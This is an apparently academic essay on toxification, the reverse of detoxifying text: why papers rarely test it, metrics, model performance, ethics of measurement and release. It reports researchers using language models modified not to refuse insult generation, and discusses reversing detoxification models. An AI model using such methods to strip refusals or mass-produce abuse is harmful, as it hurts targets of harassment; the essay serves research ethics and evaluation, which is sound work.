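If researchers always tested harmless styles in both directions, testing toxicity in only one would be good evidence of an ethical decision, even an unstated one. Some papers do test every direction. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (Liu and May, 2024) uses a collection of 11 styles, including Shakespeare and English tweets, and tests rewriting from each style into each of the other ten, for a total of 110 directions. It also tests formality in both directions. It mentions detoxification as an application of style transfer but does not test it.

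Narasimhan and colleagues likewise reported both directions for their pairs of agreeing and contradictory sentences.

But researchers sometimes skip a harmless direction too. Ruiter and colleagues scored 3ST only on making sentences more formal, though nobody thinks that making them informal is dangerous. Liu and May scored both directions on the same task, with data from the same source. Scoring only one direction is therefore weak evidence of an ethical motive.

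The two explanations are also hard to separate for toxicity, because researchers who think only about usefulness would run the same test as those who think only about harm. The harmful direction usually has no obvious customer. A website might pay for a tool that suggests milder comments, but not for one that suggests ruder ones.

### Statements that stop short of a refusal

Other researchers, like Dale and colleagues, discuss toxification in their ethics sections without clearly refusing to study it. *DiffuDetox* (Floto, Abdollah Pour and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that uses diffusion, a method better known from image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent a civil sentence, and the model learns to remove the noise using the toxic version as a guide. To rewrite a new toxic comment, the model starts from pure noise and removes it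 step by step.

The researchers trained the system only to rewrite toxic text as civil text, the task in the title, using pairs that Logacheva and colleagues had collected. This withholds toxic generation at the training stage, though nothing suggests that they meant it as a restriction.

Floto and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone could hypothetically use DiffuDetox to obtain toxic sentences from non-toxic ones, and add that the effectiveness of this "should be investigated". They could be calling for research or suggesting that the danger is unproven. The second reading fits better with their plans for future work, which include larger language models and methods better suited to text, but no test of toxification. The code and training pairs are public, so others could investigate.

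*MultiParaDetox*, which added such pairs in three more languages, comes closer to a policy. Its ethics section limits the work to detoxification "only for the positive impact side" of communication. According to that section, anyone can make text toxic by adding obscene words, and the paper's models could easily undo this.

The two reasons for leaving toxification out are the purpose of the research and how little there is to learn. Neither is a claim that measuring it would do harm. The data and models are public, but the paper reports no test of whether adding obscene words produces convincing toxic comments, or whether the models can undo it.

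More recent papers follow no common practice. In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias did not test reversing TIDE, while *CausalDetox* deliberately generated toxic paraphrases.

### A score that treats added toxicity as failure

A metric can also favour one direction. The toxicity measure that Protasov and colleagues proposed in 2025 uses three texts: the toxic input, the system's rewrite and a rewrite by a person. A classifier estimates the probability that each one is neutral. The measure then applies two rules:

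- If the system's rewrite is less likely to be neutral than the input, it scores 0.
- If it is at least as likely to be neutral as the person's rewrite, it scores 1.

Suppose the classifier gives the input a 10% chance of being neutral and the person's rewrite a 90% chance. A system's rewrite scores 1 if the classifier gives it a 95% chance, and 0 if it gives it a 5% chance. The combined score J multiplies this score by the others, so a 0 here makes J zero for that sentence, however fluent the rewrite is.

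The rule makes the measure useless for toxification as it stands. A system that followed instructions and turned a civil comment at 95% into a toxic one at 5% would score 0. Anyone comparing toxification systems would have to reverse the rules.

The rule also discards some information about detoxification, because a system that makes a comment slightly ruder gets the same zero as one that makes it far worse. In the human ratings behind the study, raters could choose the original, the rewrite or neither as the more toxic text, so the ratings show when a system added toxicity but not how much.

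Protasov and colleagues present this as a technical matter. They call the two rules "stabilization rules" and say the rules make scores behave consistently across systems. The results give some support to the wider design, since the new measure agreed with human judgments better than the old one in eight of the nine languages, all but English. The study doesn't show how much the zero rule contributed.

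The paper's ethics section is about freedom of expression and recommends that detoxification tools make suggestions and leave the final choice to the user. It does not mention toxification. The team withheld nothing here, and its code and results are public. But researchers who use the measure also take on the direction of style transfer it was built for.

### How much is policy and how much is habit

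The table shows what each team did. "Trained" means the team trained all or part of a model to write in a toxic style.

| Paper | Trained in the harmful direction? | Toxification scored or shown? | What the team made public | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melnyk and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | No | Not the datasets, as of 2022 | Not interested in that direction |
| Laugier and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes, in an appendix | Code | Limited interest to platforms, but included as a warning |
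| Dale and colleagues, 2021 | In part, because the model that guides ParaGeDi learns both styles | No | Code and data | None |
| Ruiter and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Not separately | Code and predictions | Toxic output would be a harmful application |
| Floto and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | Code | None, though they say it should be investigated |
| *MultiParaDetox*, 2024 | No | No | Data and models | Positive uses only, and toxification is easy |
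| Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024 | No | No | Code | None |
| Protasov and colleagues, 2025 | Not applicable, since the paper is about metrics | Added toxicity scores zero | Code and results | Stable scores |

Of the seven papers here that build or test rewriting systems, only the 3ST paper gives harmful output as its reason for leaving out toxification. *MultiParaDetox* is a second if a commitment to positive uses counts as a policy. Of the other five, one reports the toxic direction, one gives lack of interest as its reason, and three give no reason. Judging by these papers, researchers mostly leave out toxification from habit. But seven papers are too few to show how common refusals are in the field, and some researchers who gave no reason may have had ethical concerns.

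No team in the table says that it withheld code, data or a model to prevent toxification. Six of the seven released at least one of these. Ruiter and colleagues noted in 2022 that the datasets behind the 2018 IBM model and CAE-T5 were not public, but they did not link this to harm. They rebuilt the CAE-T5 training data from public comments. Even the one explicit refusal only limits what readers know about the harmful ability, which remains available.

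Researchers continue to leave out toxification partly because they reuse test sets. Ruiter and colleagues reused 4,878 toxic sentences from the CAE-T5 project. Floto and colleagues used the same 671 test sentences as Logacheva and colleagues so that their scores would be comparable. The benchmark behind the 2025 metric has 900 inputs in nine languages, all of them toxic. A team that wanted to measure toxification would have to find civil inputs and reverse the metric, and would have few earlier results for comparison, such as those in the CAE-T5 appendix.

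## How well models perform in the toxic direction

A method that can add toxicity may still do it badly. In 2021 Dale and colleagues argued that this is likely for systems that replace individual words. The few published scores only partly support this claim, and most of them don't measure how convincing or hurtful the toxic text is.

### The argument that toxification is harder

The argument rests on how the word-replacement system CondBERT rewrites a toxic sentence:

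1. A simple classifier gives each word a toxicity score, which it has learned from toxic and neutral sentences. CondBERT flags a word if its score is above both 0.2 and half the score of the most toxic word in the sentence.
2. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, proposes replacements for the flagged words.
3. CondBERT penalises toxic proposals and favours those closest in meaning to the original word.

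More than 80% of the text stays unchanged. According to Dale and colleagues, the method works because rude words carry most of the toxic style and have non-toxic synonyms.

The researchers argue that no words strongly mark a sentence as neutral, so CondBERT could not identify which words to replace if it were reversed to make neutral text toxic. They also call it "almost infeasible" to find the neutral words that have toxic synonyms. They expect that hardly anyone could pass the output off as real toxic comments, and that it might be no better than the output of handwritten rules for inserting rude words. They add that their arguments "do not prove" that CondBERT or their other system, ParaGeDi, cannot be used for toxification.

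### How well the premises hold up

Rude words carry much of the toxic style. A classifier judged 94% of CondBERT's rewrites civil, even though the system had replaced less than a fifth of the text. But some words that mark text as toxic are not rude. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) scored words by how strongly they are associated with toxic or non-toxic text. The word with the highest toxic score was "you", which has no civil synonym.

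CondBERT does not always replace toxic words with neutral synonyms. It replaced "selfish" with "misunderstood" and "racists" with "politicians". Three annotators rated each rewrite, and only 14% of CondBERT's sentences got full marks from all three on style, content and fluency. The others failed mainly because they distorted the original meaning. Word replacement is therefore unreliable even for detoxification, which is supposed to be the easy direction.

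The claim that neutral text has no strong markers is better supported. In the table from An and colleagues, high-scoring non-toxic words include "the", "in", "government" and "million". These suggest news writing more than civility, and replacing them would not make a sentence rude. The scores also overstate how distinctive such words are. They measure statistical confidence that a word is more common in one kind of text, so a very frequent word can score high even if the difference in frequency is small.

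Mask&Infill, one of the older systems that Dale and colleagues tested, seemed to treat "compelling" as a marker of non-toxic text and produced phrases such as "cut the compelling funding".

Polite text, however, differs from neutral text. An and colleagues made a similar table for requests between Wikipedia editors. Polite requests have clear markers, such as "thanks" and "please", and impolite ones have "why", but neutral requests have only weak markers. A system could make a polite request curt by deleting its markers, though a curt request is not necessarily toxic.

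Dale and colleagues' own data casts doubt on the claim that toxic synonyms are hard to find. They searched a large collection of English sentences paired with paraphrases machine-translated from Czech. They found 500,000 pairs in which a classifier rated one sentence much more toxic than the other, and a manual check of a sample suggested that about half were valid detoxification pairs. In 15 of the 20 pairs printed in the paper, the paraphrase is the more toxic sentence. In one, "please be quiet" becomes "keep your mouth shut". A model could learn rude equivalents from such pairs without anyone listing them by hand.

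The argument also applies better to CondBERT than to ParaGeDi, which rewrites the whole sentence and does not need to find neutral markers. ParaGeDi's obstacle is its limit on how strongly the style model can promote new words, which it has because detoxification depends more on avoiding rude words than on adding polite ones. A reversed version would probably need a looser limit, since its main task would be adding rude words. Removing the limit for detoxification raised accuracy from 95% to 99% but lowered content similarity from 0.66 to 0.35.

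Finally, a system can make a comment toxic without replacing anything. It can simply insert an insult, as the handwritten rules would.

### CAE-T5 in both directions

In the appendix to the CAE-T5 paper, Laugier and colleagues scored the same model in both directions, which allows a direct comparison. They did not combine the three civil-to-toxic scores, but applying their formula gives the cube root of 0.928 × 0.543 ÷ 9.8, or about 0.372.

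| | Toxic to civil | Civil to toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 4,878 | 305,267 |
| Transfer accuracy | 75.0% | 92.8% |
| Content similarity | 70.0% | 54.3% |
| Perplexity of the rewrites | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity of real comments in the target style | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Geometric mean | 0.466 | 0.372 |

CAE-T5 reached the intended style more often when adding toxicity than when removing it, but it kept less of the content and its output was less fluent. Its combined score was about a fifth lower.

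Nearly all of that gap comes from perplexity. Accuracy multiplied by similarity is almost the same in both directions, at 0.50 for civil to toxic and 0.53 for toxic to civil. The language model used to measure perplexity gave real toxic comments a score of 6.8, close to the 6.6 for real civil ones, so the gap doesn't seem to come from toxic comments being rare in its training data. CAE-T5's toxic rewrites had higher perplexity than real toxic comments, while its civil rewrites had lower perplexity than real civil comments.

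Accuracy is higher in the toxic direction partly because the task is easier. Adding a single rude word can make a whole comment toxic, while making a comment civil requires removing everything rude. In the earlier example about Canada, the only change in style was the word "stupid" added before "decision".

Automatic judges can also change their verdict because of a harmless word. In one of Yue's examples, Claude Haiku called a friendly recommendation toxic until "you" was changed to "they". The classifier that scored CAE-T5 may not have this weakness, but a score based on automatic verdicts is a rough measure of how toxic a rewrite is.

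The comparison has other problems:

- The two directions start from different sentences, so one set may simply be harder to rewrite. The civil sentences are also slightly longer on average.
- The classifier that scored the rewrites also selected the training and test sentences. CAE-T5 therefore learned that classifier's idea of toxicity, and other readers might disagree with it.
- The classifier missed 62% of toxic comments in an earlier test. It may have passed some rude rewrites as civil, which would inflate the 75% more than the 92.8%.

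People rated only the civil rewrites and judged just 13% of them successful, so the actual success rate for the toxic rewrites could also be far below the reported 92.8%.

The scores do not show whether CAE-T5 beats handwritten rules, because Laugier and colleagues did not test any. A rule could have inserted "stupid" before "decision" just as well, and it would have left the rest of the sentence unchanged. If a rule kept 90% of the content and matched CAE-T5 on accuracy and perplexity, its combined score would be 0.44, compared with CAE-T5's 0.372. A system that ignored its input and returned a random toxic comment would score about 0.31 if its similarity were 20%, the figure for random civil comments.

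The printed examples also show little variety. In 12 of the 15, CAE-T5 calls someone or something stupid in one way or another. Many also change what the comment claims, which helps explain the low similarity score. CAE-T5 could clearly make comments rude, but these examples give little reason to think it could imitate the range of real abuse.

### Toxic rewrites as training data

Large language models have since replaced systems like CAE-T5 in much of this research. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether such models could write the toxic half of a parallel corpus, so that nobody would have to collect it from real people. They used models modified not to refuse the task. Ordinary models often refuse or soften the text, as *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

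The researchers had five open models write toxic versions of neutral texts from two sources, the civil half of Logacheva and colleagues' ParaDetox corpus and negative film reviews from SST-2. They then trained a separate detoxification model on each set of pairs, plus one on the original human-written pairs for comparison, and tested the models on real toxic sentences from ParaDetox. The table gives each detoxification model's combined score, J, and the number of distinct insults in its training data.

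| Neutral text from | Toxic text by | J | Distinct insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 0.481 | 390 |
| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 8B | 0.459 | 310 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 0.455 | 367 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 72B | 0.451 | 293 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 0.434 | 342 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 0.428 | 320 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 72B | 0.362 | 326 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 8B | 0.349 | 363 |
| SST-2 | Qwen3 32B | 0.338 | 386 |
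| SST-2 | Cogito v1 8B | 0.334 | 371 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 0.322 | 353 |

Detoxification models trained on machine-written data all did worse than the one trained on human-written data. J was 5% to 11% lower with ParaDetox sources and 25% to 33% lower with film reviews. GPT-4.1 also compared the models' rewrites. Excluding ties, it chose those from the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of cases. The paper calls this a human evaluation, although no people rated the text.

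Pletenev and colleagues blame the worse results on a "lexical diversity gap", meaning that the models repeat a small set of insults. In the clearest example, Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appears 6,080 times.

The table gives this explanation little support. Among the machine-written sets based on ParaDetox, the one that produced the best detoxification model has the second-fewest distinct insults. The film review sets mostly have more distinct insults than the ParaDetox ones, yet all of them produced much worse models. The researchers suggest that adding insults to text that was already negative distorted its meaning. Another likely reason is that the models trained on film reviews were tested on sentences from social media and online comments.

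Machine-written text often lacks variety even when it has nothing to do with toxicity. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares ordinary responses by people and language models and finds that the human responses use more varied wording. Larger models did not produce significantly more variety than smaller ones.

Newer datasets of machine-written hate speech are more varied than older ones. In samples of 5,000 texts, *PersonaHate* (2026) found 25,129 distinct words in its own dataset and 13,593 in an earlier one. Some of this difference probably comes from longer texts, because distinct words as a share of all words rose by only 15%. The comparison doesn't include human-written hate speech, so it doesn't show how much the gap in variety between machine and human writing has closed.

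The ParaDetox experiment measures how useful machine-written toxic text is for training, not how much it can hurt. A detoxification model needs to be trained on many kinds of insults because it will encounter many kinds in use, but a single common swear word can hurt its target as much as an unusual one. Any difference between the machine's toxic text and the real comments in the test set also lowers the score, even if readers would find both equally offensive. Pletenev and colleagues did not directly score the toxic rewrites for style, content and fluency, or ask people how offensive they were.

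Still, a drop of 5% to 11% is small for model-generated text. The results suggest that by 2025 open models could produce toxic rewrites close enough to real ones to train another model nearly as well.

### Measurements from 2026

An and colleagues measured toxic output directly. Their method, SWAI, uses the word scores described above to make a language model favour words typical of a chosen style. They tested it on sentence openings from the web, taken from RealToxicityPrompts, and had GPT-4o judge whether the continuations were toxic. When the target was toxic text, SWAI succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a plain instruction. The two were apparently tested on different numbers of prompts, since the published percentages fit 40 successes in 104 attempts for SWAI and 1 in 200 for the instruction.

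The 0.5% figure is weak evidence that models are resistant to writing toxic text. An and colleagues used base versions of Llama, which are not trained to follow instructions, so the request may have had no effect. Most attempts failed even with SWAI, possibly because too few suitable words were available. SWAI boosts only words that the model already rates as plausible. When the target was toxic, up to 7% of the boosted words were more typical of non-toxic text, compared with at most 2.4% for most other targets.

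The researchers call their method "directionally symmetric" and tested this by steering with the wrong table of scores. Swapping the polite and impolite tables cut accuracy by roughly 50 percentage points. The drop shows that the table determines the direction, but not that a model performs equally well in both directions.

The politeness test is closer to style transfer, because the instructions asked for rewrites that kept the meaning. Llama 3.1 8B with SWAI produced the intended tone 77% of the time, averaged over polite, neutral and impolite targets. But An and colleagues did not measure how much of the content the rewrites kept, so a rude rewrite that changed the subject would have counted as a success.

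*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) also bears on Dale and colleagues' prediction that people could not pass machine-made toxicity off as real. The researchers had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Before they tuned the models' output, a classifier could tell the replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms. Human readers might still not notice the difference, since the paper also cites evidence that people often fail to recognise machine-written conversations.

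Models can err by being too toxic as well as too mild. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested tended to be more toxic than the users they were imitating. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) found that when models wrote cyberbullying dialogues, bullies and their supporters were more toxic than victims, as in real dialogues, but the overall level of toxicity differed substantially from the real data.

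None of these newer studies scores toxic rewrites of civil comments on style, content and fluency together. The CAE-T5 appendix did so in 2021, but the model it evaluated is now several generations old.

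## Arguments for and against measuring toxic output

Hardly anyone tests how well current models turn civil comments toxic. Ruiter and colleagues explained their refusal to score toxic output in a single clause. A fuller argument for restriction has four premises:

1. Published scores show people who want to misuse a model which method works best.
2. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, rewards researchers for improving the harmful ability.
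3. People have to read newly written abuse to check the results.
4. Toxic output has no legitimate use that would justify these costs.

If all four hold, researchers should not measure toxification.

The first two premises are reconstructions. Detoxification researchers warn about misuse of data and models, but the warnings in *SynthDetoxM* and *DetoxLLM* don't mention scores. *SynthDetoxM* warns that someone could use its datasets to build models that spread offensive content, and *DetoxLLM* has a similar warning about its corpus and models.

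The third premise has appeared in print as a general concern about harmful text, but not as a reason to skip toxification tests. The fourth has partly appeared in print, since Hallinan and colleagues call generating toxic text from non-toxic text "a malicious application which we condemn", but they don't discuss testing for it. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because the other three only list drawbacks, and researchers accept drawbacks when the benefit is large enough.

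### Scores as a guide for misusers

Most detoxification teams publish their code. If a paper ranked five systems by how well they make comments toxic, a reader who wanted to harass people could download the top-ranked one instead of trying all five.

A published ranking of systems would save a harasser some time, but perhaps not much else, because anyone can run ten comments through each system and see which results are rudest. A harasser can also write insults by hand, insert rude words with a simple rule, or ask a general language model. If these methods work about as well as the best system in the ranking, publishing the ranking adds little risk.

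Some researchers already rely on similar reasoning. Saglam and Kalogerias see little malicious value in reversing their method. Liu and May acknowledge that theirs could make normal text offensive. They also argue that style transfer is not yet good enough for loss of privacy or imitation of an author's style to be a significant concern. Neither team tested its method in the toxic direction.

Claims like these depend on how well a system can turn civil text into toxic text, which the missing tests would measure. Suppose a handwritten rule produces convincing toxic versions of 60 out of 100 civil comments, a general language model 85, and a specialised system 87. The specialised system then adds almost nothing to what the general model can do, whereas it would add a lot if the figures were 60, 65 and 95. A researcher who refuses to run the test can't say which case is closer to the truth,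 or whether the danger is large enough to justify refusing.

A supporter of restriction can reply that a team could run the comparison, use it to decide what to release, and keep the ranking private. This addresses the concern about misusers, but a supporter who makes this argument can no longer claim that nobody should measure toxic output.

Transfer accuracy would be a poor guide for a harasser anyway. Classifiers measure it, and websites also use classifiers to find toxic comments, so the system with the highest accuracy may produce the abuse that is easiest to catch. Results showing which system's output people find hurtful and filters miss would be more dangerous. The first premise is much stronger for such results than for the scores researchers normally report.

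### Scores as a target for researchers

Detoxification research shows how a system can use an evaluation score to choose its output. DiffuDetox, the diffusion model from Floto and colleagues, generates 20 candidate rewrites of each toxic comment and keeps the one with the highest J. The researchers also report J as a measure of the model's quality. It scored 0.67, slightly above the 0.66 for human rewriters. Someone with an automatic score for toxification could likewise use it to pick the most effective of 20 toxic rewrites.

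A benchmark could instead encourage researchers to make models harder to misuse, by ranking released detoxification models on how poorly they toxify text after someone has tried to reverse them. But a harasser could use the same ranking to find the models that toxify best. Harassers could also still use the scoring program to choose outputs, although public toxicity classifiers already make much of that possible.

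An agreement not to build benchmarks would also have limited reach. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier arguments against banning lines of research, which hold that bans are hard to enforce across borders, rules go out of date quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which results will prove harmful. The alternatives discussed in the paper include restricting publication and punishing misuse.

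They also surveyed people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes style transfer. Respondents rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation averaged 3.8, and work on datasets and evaluation averaged 3.1. With only 48 complete responses, the survey is weak evidence that generation is more vulnerable, but these respondents did not consider evaluation risk-free.

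The second premise is therefore plausible for a public contest to write the most effective toxic text, but it gives little reason to avoid a single test without competitors.

### Harm to people who read the output

In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) write that harmful text can hurt the people it describes, the people who work with it, and the people who read the research. They recommend briefing annotators, limiting how much they read, checking in with them and offering psychological support. For publications, they recommend content warnings, few examples, and placeholders for slurs. But they call avoiding all such research "untenable", because harmful content already exists in many datasets and in the world.

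Two surveys of paid raters found very different levels of harm. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) repeatedly asked people who were labeling toxic text how the work affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without such language. In their most negative answers, 30% said it hurt them "much more" and 32% "a bit more". These figures probably overstate how people usually felt.

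In pilot studies for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 120 raters tried to make a chatbot break its rules, and none reported that this affected their well-being more than similar tasks without harmful language. Most thought they had seen no harmful language. A toxification test would resemble the first study more closely, since every successful output is toxic.

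Research on professional moderators suggests that regular exposure to distressing material can be harmful. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But more than a third of the moderators had encountered child sexual abuse material, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of rude text alone.

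In *HateBuffer*, a smaller experiment that used only text, Park et al. (2025) had 80 people each moderate 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments. Others saw versions that hid the target, softened the offensive words, or did both but let the moderator reveal the original. Softened comments seemed less hateful, yet people in every group reported more negative emotion and fatigue afterwards. No group moderated only harmless comments, so some of the increase may come from judging 100 comments in a row.

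Producing abuse may affect people differently from reading it. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make an AI system generate harmful output. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that playing the part of an abuser can bring guilt and shame as well as distress. Part of their evidence is indirect, from an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed signs of stress, even when the learner communicated only by text. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that success in this work means finding and reviewing increasingly harmful content. Similarly, better toxification models produce text that is more unpleasant to read.

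Red-teaming can also benefit the people who do it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of less prestigious South Korean universities to get language models to produce stereotypes about people like them. The participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also a stronger sense of agency, because they felt they were protecting others. They had volunteered after a warning about the content, and the researchers had excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma. Crowd workers who take a rating task for the money might feel differently.

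People who read the published examples would see far less abuse than the raters, but repeated exposure to hate does affect readers. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) combined results from 55 studies in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* and found that exposure worsens attitudes toward the targeted groups. They also found a large effect on depressive symptoms, based on only two experiments. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxic text, and readers see much less abuse in a few labeled examples than in a stream of hateful posts.

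Automatic scoring is the simplest answer to the third premise, since a program can score toxic rewrites without anyone reading them. But automatic scores often disagree with human judgments, so people would still have to check a sample, though it could be small. Three people reading 200 rewrites each would do 600 readings in total, whereas a professional moderator may make thousands of decisions in a shift.

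If harm to raters rules out human evaluation of toxification, it also rules out the human evaluation of detoxification that researchers already do. To judge whether a detoxification model has kept a comment's meaning, a rater has to read the toxic original. A toxification test would also include one toxic text per pair, the model's rewrite of a civil comment.

A supporter of restriction could accept this but argue that an extra test still means more reading for human evaluators. Liu and May reduced this burden in their human studies by removing texts with profane language. Doing the same in a toxification test would remove many of the outputs it is meant to assess.

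### Defensive uses of toxic text

Moderation filters learn from labeled comments, but the training data often contains few hateful ones. *ToxiGAN* describes a system that generates more of them. The system is a generative adversarial network, in which generators produce text and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real text. ToxiGAN has a separate generator for each category of toxic text, such as racism or sexism.

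The generators first learn to imitate real toxic texts, then alternate between two training goals. In one round, a generator learns to make its sentences less similar to a pool of neutral sentences. In the next, it learns to produce sentences that the discriminator classifies as real examples of the category. Training only for the first goal could produce nonsense, which is also unlike a neutral sentence, and training only for the second could leave the text too mild. Llama 3.2, a general language model, writes only the neutral sentences.

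The researchers tested the method on four public datasets:

- tweets labeled as racist, sexist or neither;
- chat messages from gaming communities on Discord, labeled by type of abuse, such as slander or irony;
- posts from Twitter and Gab, labeled mainly by the group they target;
- Reddit posts that start a hateful exchange, respond to one, or contain no hate.

For each dataset, they kept half of the training data and replaced the rest with text from various sources. They then trained two classifiers, BERT and the similar RoBERTa, and measured how well each detected hateful text. Their main measure for this, hate-F1, combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags:

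F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives the average over the four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Text added to the remaining half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies of real toxic texts | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Real toxic texts translated into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Texts by GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Texts by Mistral, given five real examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
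| Texts by ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The real texts that had been left out | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN improved detection by 2.7 points with BERT and 2.0 with RoBERTa, about as much as restoring the real texts. The gains with BERT ranged from 4.1 points on the tweets to 1.3 on the Reddit posts. Without the neutral sentences, BERT's score was 44.3, barely above the score with no added text.

These gains show that toxic output has a legitimate use, but not whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The improvement is modest, and researchers can get some of it without inventing new abuse. Translating real toxic texts into German and back gave 1.6 of the 2.7 points with BERT and 0.8 of the 2.0 with RoBERTa. With BERT, this simpler method beat ToxiGAN on the tweets.

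ToxiGAN also generates text from scratch, so it does not perform toxification in the strict sense. But style transfer has defensive uses too. Pletenev and colleagues used toxic rewrites to train detoxification models. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers use style transfer to create extra training data and to attack language models with unusual styles. Training on such attacks can make models more robust. The survey favours disclosing the risks of style transfer over abandoning the tools.

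Anyone who generates toxic training data has to check its quality. ToxiGAN used an automatic scorer to check that its generated text was at least about as toxic as the real data. But moderators care most about how much the filter trained on that data improves, and publishing that result gives a harasser little information about which system writes the most hurtful comments.

### Three kinds of test

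The premises apply very differently to different tests, and a public leaderboard for toxification is the easiest to object to. It would show anyone who wanted to misuse the methods which ones rank highest, and it would reward researchers for improving their rank. If people rated the entries, they would have to read worse abuse as the methods improved. The benefit is hard to see, because a filter developer needs toxic examples or a better filter, and a ranking provides neither. General language models might top the leaderboard, in which case misusers would learn little from it, but that would not be a good reason to build one.

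A team can avoid most of these problems by testing privately and reporting a single number. For example, it could run 500 civil comments through its detoxification model in reverse, score the output automatically, and publish only the success rate. A harasser couldn't tell from that rate which method is best, unless many teams published comparable rates and readers used them to rank the methods.

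The greater danger is that the number misleads people. CAE-T5 reached 92.8% accuracy in the toxic direction, but one rewrite that Laugier and colleagues printed turned "great effort and great season" into "stupid and horrible move by this team", which keeps almost none of the content. A better number would be the share of rewrites that are toxic, fluent and faithful to the original. Readers would also need the same figure for a handwritten rule to tell how much the model adds.

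Measurement is most justified when it tests, before release, whether a detoxification model can be reversed at all. If switching a control code makes the model write toxic text, the developer can train a one-way version and release that instead. The test needs few toxic outputs and no ranking. Publishing a positive result would give misusers some information, but researchers often acknowledge in their ethics statements that reversal is possible anyway.

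When the reversal involves further training, testers should give the same training to an ordinary model that never learned to detoxify text, for comparison. If that model becomes equally good at toxification, the ability came from the new training, and releasing the detoxification model adds little risk. A failed reversal is weaker evidence than a successful one, because someone with more data or time might succeed, so testers should report how much data and time they used.

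### Comparison with dangerous-capability testing

Organisations in other fields already publish scores for harmful abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reports how well they perform at tasks such as breaking into simulated computer networks, but withholds details that could help someone carry out a real attack. This is a useful precedent for the private test because it shows that an organisation can inform the public about a danger without publishing instructions.

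The comparison with cyberattack tests fails in several ways, not all of which favour restriction. Toxic comments can hurt the people who rate them, whereas an attack on a simulated network harms nobody. Toxification scores are also harder to interpret, because people disagree about what is toxic, while an attack either succeeds or fails. But anyone can write an insult, whereas serious cyberattacks take skills that most people lack, so withholding the details of toxification protects people less, and testing for it is less urgent.

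Detoxification researchers also tend to work in small teams without the institute's staff and procedures for handling dangerous results. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about their institutions' support for preventing misuse. When asked how they prevented it, respondents most often said they took no steps.

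## Limits on publishing models, data and code

Withholding a toxification score keeps readers from learning how well a model adds toxicity, but doesn't stop them from using the model that way. The code and the news comments used to train CAE-T5 are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can train the model and use it to add toxicity, the direction that the paper's main tables leave out. The code for EPAAE is public too, and someone with labeled comments could try it on toxicity, which Narasimhan and colleagues never did.

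Leaving out a score for toxic generation matters most to people who rely on the paper. A website owner who reads it can't tell how much damage the model could do if someone reversed it, but a harasser can still find out by running the code. To restrict toxic generation, a team has to withhold or change the model or code.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The value of restricting a release depends partly on whether publication would do more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare these two effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

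They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the research but too little to have done it themselves. The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people would work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and what it would cost to spread.

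Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders on balance, because a programmer can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper on locks, which showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks. They argue that AI misuse is often closer to the lock case because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

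The paper doesn't discuss detoxification, but its framework applies to it. Harassers can already write insults, but a reversed detoxification model can produce thousands of rude versions of other people's comments, each on the original subject. A harasser who can't program gains most from a finished model with a simple interface. The published equations help only people with technical training, many of whom could have thought of reversing the model by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A finished model that works in both directions is therefore the riskiest thing to release, and the paper describing it is the least risky.

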